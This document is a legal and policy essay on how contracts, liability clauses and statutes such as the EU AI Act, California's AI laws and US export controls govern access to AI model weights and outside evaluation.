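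Some recipients of a legal notice comply without disputing it. The Heretic project removed its Llama derivatives after receiving a notice sent on Meta's behalf, but it also began setting up mirrors, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

### Termination and exclusion

A downloaded model keeps working after termination, so the threat is strongest when the recipient still needs something from the provider, such as updates.

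A dispute over legal data shows how this leverage works. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its database to a start-up called Alexi in 2021. It later ended the licence and sued, alleging that Alexi had trained models on the data and built a rival service. Alexi denies any breach. It asked the court for an emergency order because it needed Fastcase's updated data, but the law firm Proskauer reports that in December 2025 the judge found the harm "too speculative". New court decisions come out every day, so a legal database without updates soon loses value. A language model becomes outdated within months, so its provider has similar leverage. The provider of a protein model may have less, because a laboratory may be happy to use the same model for years.

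Excluding a whole institution, as the biobanks do, works best for a provider whose models the institution can't easily replace. Providers that agree on a shared blacklist could break competition law, because this would be a joint boycott by competitors. Sokhansanj suggests a narrower arrangement, in which the government would give AI companies antitrust protection for sharing information about fraudulent accounts. Each company could then decide for itself whom to ban.

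### Proving a loss

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the provider in the position it would have been in if the recipient had kept its promise. If a laboratory with a $50,000 research licence uses the model in a product, and a commercial licence costs $400,000, the provider can claim the $350,000 difference. A provider that gave the weights away free, or has never sold them, has no such price from which to calculate its loss.

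X's contract claim against Bright Data failed for a different reason. According to Variant, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the claim because the only damage X had alleged came from copying and selling the posts, and copyright law displaced a contract claim for that damage. A provider should also plead any losses caused by the forbidden access itself, such as computing costs and security work.

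Safety harms are even harder to recover for, because someone other than the provider usually suffers them. Suppose a university leaks a model's weights, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, costing the hospital $30 million. The provider may have lost nothing, and contract law generally compensates it only for its own losses. The hospital has no contract with the university. It could sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the leaked model made the attack possible and that the criminal couldn't have carried it out with a model anyone can download. The university would also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack. A paragraph in the contract describing the danger would weaken that argument, but it wouldn't help the hospital show that the attack depended on the leaked model.

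An indemnity covers part of this gap, but the university has to pay the provider's costs only if the hospital sues the provider. Individual users have often agreed to an indemnity without noticing. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found indemnities from users in virtually all of them.

### Agreed sums and liability caps

The parties can agree in advance on a sum owed for a breach, known as liquidated damages, so that the provider doesn't have to prove its loss. Courts enforce these clauses within limits, because a contract may compensate a party but not punish the other side. American courts generally ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove. A $10 million charge for every breach, from a late report to a public leak, looks like a penalty.

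English law gives the provider more freedom to set a sum payable on breach. Since 2015, the test has been whether that sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the parking company nothing. A provider with a legitimate interest in keeping dangerous weights contained could use the same argument.

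Under either system, the contract should set different sums for different breaches and record how the parties chose them. As an illustration, a research agreement might set $1,000 for each day a deletion certificate is late, $50,000 for letting an unapproved person use the model and $2 million for a leak caused by ignoring the security rules. A provider that expects an accident to cost it $200,000 in investigation and legal fees should have some basis for asking for $2 million.

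A liability cap can prevent a provider from recovering damages after a breach. Newman and Sawicki found that most of the terms they studied strictly cap what users can recover from providers. In negotiated contracts, the cap often protects both sides, and a common formula limits liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Under that formula, a laboratory that gets the weights for free would owe no damages.

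The provider should exclude confidentiality breaches, deliberate transfers and false certificates from the ordinary liability cap. A university will probably refuse unlimited liability for these, and few could pay for the damage from a leaked frontier model. A separate, higher cap that matches the university's insurance, perhaps $10 million, is worth more to the provider than unlimited liability the university can't pay. The insurer should confirm that the policy covers sums agreed by contract, since many policies don't.

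### Injunctions, arbitration and courts abroad

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, for example to hand over a drive or take a product offline. The provider must usually show that money would be an inadequate remedy, and the difficulty of proving damages helps it do so. It also needs evidence. The judge in the Fastcase case wanted corroboration of Alexi's claimed harm, and a provider asking for an emergency order should expect the same. Many contracts include a clause in which the recipient accepts that a breach would cause irreparable harm. The clause is worth having, but judges can ignore it.

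An injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant break it, so it is most useful in the first hours, when one known laboratory still has the only unauthorized copy. Once thousands of strangers have the weights, the injunction doesn't bind them, and a judge may see little point in ordering one laboratory to stop using weights that are already widely available.

Arbitration replaces the judge with a private decision-maker. It suits disputes about weights because the parties can keep the evidence secret, but an arbitrator has no power over a hosting site or anyone else who didn't agree to arbitrate. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the terms they studied, and many of those clauses exempt intellectual property disputes. A drafter should include the same exemption and also keep the right to ask a court for an urgent injunction.

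Arbitration is also useful against foreign companies. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. No comparable treaty gives American court judgments such wide reach. Variant expects Anthropic could win a judgment against a Chinese laboratory but would rarely be able to enforce it. That is probably right for a company like DeepSeek, but less obviously so for Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States.

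The provider would still have to prove that the foreign company agreed to the contract. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that layers of accounts and intermediaries make this difficult. A company that used false names can deny that it accepted an arbitration clause, and the denial may be true if it bought the answers from a reseller.

### The enforcement record since 2025

Henderson and Lemley found no response to breaches other than account suspensions, and public reports suggest that little has changed for frontier models since then. Anthropic complained about Alibaba to US lawmakers (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*), but there is no sign that it has sued any of the companies it named.

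At the 2026 trial of his case against OpenAI, Musk acknowledged that xAI, an American company, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (quoted in Sokhansanj). OpenAI's terms forbid such distillation, yet it doesn't appear to have brought a claim against xAI. The difficulty of suing in China therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of claims. The legal doubts that Henderson and Lemley describe are a more likely reason.

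A few related cases have reached court. Sokhansanj mentions a suit alleging that jailbreaking was theft of trade secrets, which settled before any ruling on the merits. The description fits *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, a dispute between two medical AI companies. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to bypass the safeguards on its hosted OpenAI models, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft based that case mainly on computer misuse and similar laws, which don't require the defendant to have signed anything.

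Fastcase's complaint against Alexi may be the best guide to what a model provider would ask for after a breach. According to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, Fastcase wants damages, Alexi's profits from the alleged breach, a permanent injunction and the destruction of the model weights trained on Fastcase's data. A ruling on whether the weights must be destroyed would be relevant to contract clauses on distilled models.

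This record covers only public disputes. Arbitrations and settlements are usually confidential, so a provider may have recovered money from a customer without anyone else hearing of it.

### When a breach pays

A company thinking only of money would compare what it gains from a breach with what it expects to lose. The expected loss is the chance of detection, times the chance that the provider then enforces the contract successfully, times what successful enforcement would cost the company. If a breach is worth $2 million to the company, for example, it would breach only if its expected loss were below $2 million.

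| Situation | Calculation | Expected loss | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection | 0.3 × 0.25 × $20 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Strong detection | 0.9 × 0.25 × $20 million | $4.5 million | No |
| Strong detection, but the company has only $5 million | 0.9 × 0.25 × $5 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
| Weak detection, but the company also loses access worth $5 million whenever it is caught | 0.3 × ($5 million + 0.25 × $20 million) | $3 million | No |

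With the other numbers unchanged, the breach is no longer profitable once the chance of detection passes 40%. Loss of access is a strong deterrent because the provider can impose it without winning a lawsuit. A larger agreed sum doesn't deter a company that can't pay it, and it may also lower the chance of detection by making an honest recipient less willing to report a leak.

Customers can do the same calculation about a provider that holds their confidential data. According to an article on Lawfare, an AI provider might decide that breaking its promises is worth the legal risk. A business customer should therefore ask for the right to audit the provider and for agreed sums payable on breach.

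The calculation doesn't apply to a researcher who accidentally leaves an unencrypted drive on a train, because the researcher didn't choose to breach the contract. Encryption and training do more to prevent such accidents than a bigger penalty. The calculation also leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the money to a university that depends on others trusting it with data, but hardly at all to someone using a false name.

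The calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders. If the leaked model helps someone cause $500 million of damage, the company's gain is still $2 million and its expected loss is unchanged. Even if a provider set the agreed sum high enough to deter every company that can pay it, the victims of an accidental leak would be no better off unless they received some of the money, and no amount would help anyone killed in the attack.

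## Whether contracts can take the place of regulation

A company deciding whether to breach a contract has no financial reason to consider harm to people outside the contract, and preventing such harm is normally a job for regulation. But AI regulation is patchy and the contracts already exist, which makes them an appealing substitute. In 2024 the US government asked whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice. In its answer, which Henderson and Lemley quote, Meta cited the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 use policy prohibits.

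### What contracts do better than statutes

Contracts can be quicker to put in place than regulation. Altman promised deeper access for outside evaluators in September 2026, and about two months later OpenAI had agreements with four organisations. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in the same week as Altman's promise, but the state has until January 1, 2029 to set up a register of auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

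A provider can also tailor a contract to the recipient, with one page of terms for a biology laboratory borrowing a small model and a hundred negotiated pages for a cloud company. A statute has to rely on general categories. SB 53, for instance, classifies models by the computing power used to train them, so it can treat two equally dangerous models differently.

National borders limit contracts less than they limit regulation. A Californian provider and a Kenyan university can immediately agree on the same security rules, although no legislature has authority over both of them.

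Mistakes in contracts are also easier to fix. If a week proves too short for companies to check METR's drafts, the next agreement can allow two. Replacing a bad statute is more disruptive. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, and a new law rewrote much of it on September 30. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) warns that companies will have to revisit many of the measures they had just put in place.

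In the United States, contracts can also restrict speech that the government can't ban. The First Amendment protects most hate speech and a good deal of disinformation, but it doesn't stop a private company from refusing to supply people who produce them. Henderson and Lemley, who are generally sceptical of AI companies' terms, accept this as an advantage of contracts.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. The argument is strong for models offered through an API but much weaker for downloaded weights, because the provider can't see how people use them any better than the police can.

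### Where private terms fall short

A provider chooses its own terms and can ignore a breach. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on harmful use, because only the bans on competition protect revenue. The record so far is mixed. Distillation has caused the most prominent disputes, but Microsoft did sue the group that bypassed the safeguards on its hosted models. Microsoft had no obligation to act, whereas US health privacy rules require a hospital to act on violations it knows about. AI providers can often change their terms at any time as well. Newman and Sawicki found that the overwhelming majority of the terms they studied allowed this and gave users no such right.

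People harmed by the misuse of a model usually have no contract with anyone involved. The prohibitions in Stable Diffusion's licence would cover making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people made such images anyway, and Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit over it. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered them, under California's law on unfair business practices, and didn't have to show that anyone had accepted a licence. A licence could give the people in the images a right to sue, but they would still have to find a defendant who had accepted it.

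Recipients who need access have little bargaining power. A doctoral student can't renegotiate an API agreement, and even METR accepted a clause that let companies leave its pilot silently. Large customers have more leverage and can push for looser terms, as when the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions. In each case the terms depend on which side needs the deal more, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

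Competition also puts careful providers at a disadvantage. If one provider inspects every laboratory that borrows its weights and a rival publishes a similar model under the MIT licence, most laboratories will choose the rival's model. If open models can roughly match the frontier within a few quarters, as Truth on the Market suggests, the careful provider's conditions matter for only a few months. Providers that agreed among themselves to require inspections could break competition law, but a statute could impose the requirement on all of them. Even under a national statute, though, a developer abroad could still publish weights that anyone can download.

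Finally, a contract does not bind someone who steals the weights. A provider can write security duties into its agreements with staff, hosts and laboratories, but it decides how much to spend on security. It has little commercial reason to spend more than the weights are worth to it, even if a theft would harm the public far more than the provider. SB 53 puts some pressure on large developers by requiring them to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

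### Proposals for changing the law on AI terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that statutes, "not private fiat", should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They argue that companies' terms discourage honest researchers, who read them, and do little to stop criminals. Some researchers who published unwelcome results have faced accusations from AI companies that they broke the terms by distilling the companies' models. The terms can also create a false sense of security, and some would do harm if people obeyed them. If every provider banned medical diagnosis, for example, patients could lose a useful tool without any legislature having considered the question.

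Sexual deepfakes are an example of what a statute can add to a contract. Henderson and Lemley wrote that legislatures should ban them, and in May 2025 the TAKE IT DOWN Act became US law. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The crime doesn't depend on which model someone used or whether its licence was passed on with the weights. The police may find it as hard as a provider does to learn what happens on a private computer, but they can get a warrant to search it.

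Henderson and Lemley's best argument for statutes is that statutes go through a political process, while a company writes its terms alone. But companies try to influence that process. During a dispute in July 2026 over possible US restrictions on Chinese models, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The article is openly hostile, but a provider that sells closed models does have a commercial interest in strict rules for open ones. Henderson and Lemley think that banning open models would be against the public interest. They would also like courts to enforce some narrow contract terms on responsible use.

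Newman and Sawicki are more concerned with terms that take away users' legal rights. In August 2026 they proposed voiding some of these terms and penalising companies that keep using them.

They expect little benefit from making companies explain their terms better. One large study they cite found that only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to linked terms. Disclosing an unenforceable term can even backfire by making people more likely to believe that it binds them.

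Newman and Sawicki want legislatures to void the most one-sided terms, including clauses that make ordinary users cover a provider's copyright losses and caps that limit what a user can recover to $100, $50 or nothing. A Senate bill from July 2025 would void compulsory arbitration and class-action waivers for one new type of claim about misused data. They consider the bill too narrow, since a provider could still defeat most claims with a damages cap.

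Voiding a term doesn't make companies remove it. California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses against employees since 1872, yet employers kept putting them in contracts, and workers kept obeying them. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalties in addition to voiding terms, especially for companies that combine several one-sided terms.

The evidence about non-compete clauses is persuasive, but penalties for unenforceable terms would need care because nobody knows yet which restrictions on model weights a court would enforce. A company facing a fine for any unenforceable term might delete its ban on malware along with its ban on competition. A legislature should instead list the terms it forbids. US law already bars terms in standard contracts that stop customers from posting negative reviews, and a similar statute could void terms that stop researchers from publishing honest test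 results.

### Laws that require licence terms

California's AI Transparency Act tried to use private licences for a public purpose. It requires providers of AI systems to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio (but not text) that their systems make, so that people can check where the material came from. The original version, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces, also required providers to bind their licensees by contract to keep the marking feature. A provider that knew a licensee had disabled the feature had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

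Henderson and Lemley doubted that contracts could take the place of regulation. Revoking an unenforceable licence for model weights achieves very little, and they saw little reason for anyone to comply with one.

The September amendment, SB 1000, replaced the revocation rule. Morrison Foerster describes the current procedure:

1. A provider that licenses its system must tell the licensee about its duties under the Act.
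2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send it a notice.
3. A licensee that gets the notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and making it available, and must tell the provider which it did.
4. If the licensee doesn't reply, or admits that it has done neither, the provider must report it to the state's Attorney General.

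This is a better design because the licensee's duty now comes from the statute, so a licensee can't escape it by arguing that nobody owns copyright in the weights. The provider also can no longer quietly tolerate a known breach. But the provider has no duty to monitor licensees, so it may never learn of a breach, and it can't send a notice to an anonymous person who downloaded the file. A drafter can partly fix this by requiring recipients to report any change that affects the marking.

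SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California. A university that puts its own image generator online should check whether the Act covers it. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), which describes the Act before the amendment, the state can seek $5,000 per violation per day, but private citizens can't sue. From January 2027, sites that host AI systems must not knowingly offer systems without the hidden marks. That rule may do more than any licence, since a few large sites distribute most open models and the state can find them.

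In a 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed the option of having the government "require review and approval of model licenses" before developers released weights. The agency instead recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. A reviewer could have insisted on clearer restrictions or a duty to report leaks, but an approved licence, like any other, doesn't bind people who never accept it.

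### A legal right to access

Contracts give outsiders access only if the company agrees. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes that decision away from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Academic researchers apply to a national regulator for the data they need to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

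If the regulator approves a researcher, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Its request must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The detailed rules for this procedure have applied since October 29, 2025.

The Act also limits what companies can forbid in their terms. It separately entitles qualified researchers to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, one of which concerned this right. X's terms had banned researchers from collecting public posts automatically. In an American court, researchers would probably have had to argue that copyright law preempted the ban.

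Legislators wrote Article 40 for social networks and online search, so it provides access to data about posts and recommendations but doesn't entitle anyone to a language model's weights. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. A similar right for frontier models could sensibly start with supervised grey-box access on the provider's premises. The researcher and the provider would still need a contract covering logins, security and deletion, but the provider could no longer refuse access because it disliked the researcher's earlier work.

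### Laws that call for outside evaluation

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act by other means. The Commission has been able to fine providers under these rules since August 2026.

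The Code expects signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A company could abuse the second exception by offering terms so restrictive that no serious evaluator accepts, then reporting that it found no one. When a company claims this exception, the Commission should ask to see the terms it offered.

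After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards if there is one. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators disclose flaws responsibly and meet some other conditions. This promise is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. However, companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves, so academics they don't choose gain no protection.

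In the United States, the states have legislated first. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's two September laws regulate the auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua describes as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A voluntary project like Apollo's at OpenAI probably falls outside that definition, but an evaluator should check before promising that its report will satisfy a regulator.

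OpenAI supported both Californian laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The concern is fair for small evaluators, which could have to pay to register in several states for the same work.

A law that requires an audit doesn't guarantee that the audit will be good. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which dozens of researchers published in January 2026, points out that companies now give access under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The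 paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and says the leading ones should reach the second soon, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

Several of the paper's other proposals would change the contracts directly. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they had audited. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report even if the public got a redacted one. Each finding would include the assumptions behind it and expire when they stopped being true. This clause is useful to copy because a company can change its model the week after an audit.

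The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that inspects the accounting firms of listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This part can't work by contract alone, since a company could hire an auditor the body had rejected. The paper favours private auditors partly to avoid depending on the government's limited expertise, but its plan still depends on the government to make the standards binding.

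### Laws that block a transfer

Export controls do the opposite of Article 40, stopping a provider from giving access even when it wants to. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". A provider might therefore have needed a licence to share its weights with one vetted foreign university, but not to publish them for anyone to download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post on these policies, calls the rule "dead on arrival". In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule.

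On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on July 1, but no customer contract could have kept them available in the meantime.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Officials acted on a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, without a formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects to officials improvising it under a law meant for something else, after customers had started using the model. The criticism is convincing, because providers have no standard to design for and researchers can't plan a six-month study around a model that may be withdrawn without warning.

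A separate executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two models overnight will find it hard to decline a voluntary test. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

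Access agreements should now expressly cover government orders to suspend access. The provider needs the right to comply. In return, the recipient should get prompt notice, a refund, an extension to make up for the lost time and, where possible, access to an older model that the order doesn't cover. An evaluator also needs to know whether the provider may share the evaluator's confidential findings with the government during a pre-release review.

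### The free speech objection

A law that requires permission to publish model weights may violate the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech before it happens. In Bernstein v. US Department of Justice (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the government couldn't require a licence to export the source code of encryption software, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a final appeal ruling on the question.

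It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that it doesn't, because weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to count as speech. If courts accepted that claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, which a law survives only if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

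Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights file itself. A programmer can read source code and learn how an encryption method works, but nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. The other side can reply that scientists publish weights for others to study, much as they publish data. A model's answers are harder to treat as its developer's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. The essay still accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

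Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats the constitutional protection of code as a firm barrier to licensing, but the case law is mixed. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

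*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) gives the most practical advice, which is to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. In other fields, such protections have meant clear standards, short deadlines for the licensing agency and prompt court review. They would improve a licensing system even if the Constitution didn't require them, and they would have made the June order against Anthropic easier to defend.

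Private access agreements mostly avoid this problem, since a researcher who signs a confidentiality clause voluntarily gives up some freedom to speak. But they lose this advantage if the government dictates the clause. For example, a company may ban lawful disinformation in its licence, but a statute requiring every company to do so would face much the same challenge as a direct ban.

### Dividing the work between contracts and law

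Every agreement depends on ordinary contract and trade secret law. Lawmakers have to decide where they also need rules specific to AI.

| Task | Who can do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting security, user and deletion rules for a known recipient | Contracts alone | The parties know the laboratory and the model better than a legislature does |
| Protecting secrets during an evaluation | Contracts alone | Both sides want the work to happen, and trade secret law already supports the promise |
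| Dividing costs and losses between provider and recipient | Contracts alone, if both can bargain | With standard terms, the stronger side decides |
| Getting independent researchers in when a provider refuses | Contracts with a statute behind them | The law grants the right, and the contract settles the practical details |
| Letting evaluators publish unwelcome findings | Contracts with a statute behind them | An evaluator that depends on a company for access can't always insist |
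| Restricting people further down the chain | Contracts with a statute behind them | A duty in a statute survives when someone deletes the licence |
| Setting a minimum standard for all providers | Law only | A rival can always offer looser terms |
| Punishing thieves and compensating injured strangers | Law only | Neither has a contract with the provider |
| Recalling weights that thousands of people have copied | Nobody | Neither a court nor a regulator can find every copy |

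A legislature could start with a small reform by voiding clauses that let a developer block an evaluator's report, while still letting the developer remove genuine secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already worked with METR without the right to approve its reports, which suggests that developers could accept this change. Companies might respond by inviting no evaluators at all, so the reform would work best alongside a duty to accept an audit, as in Illinois.
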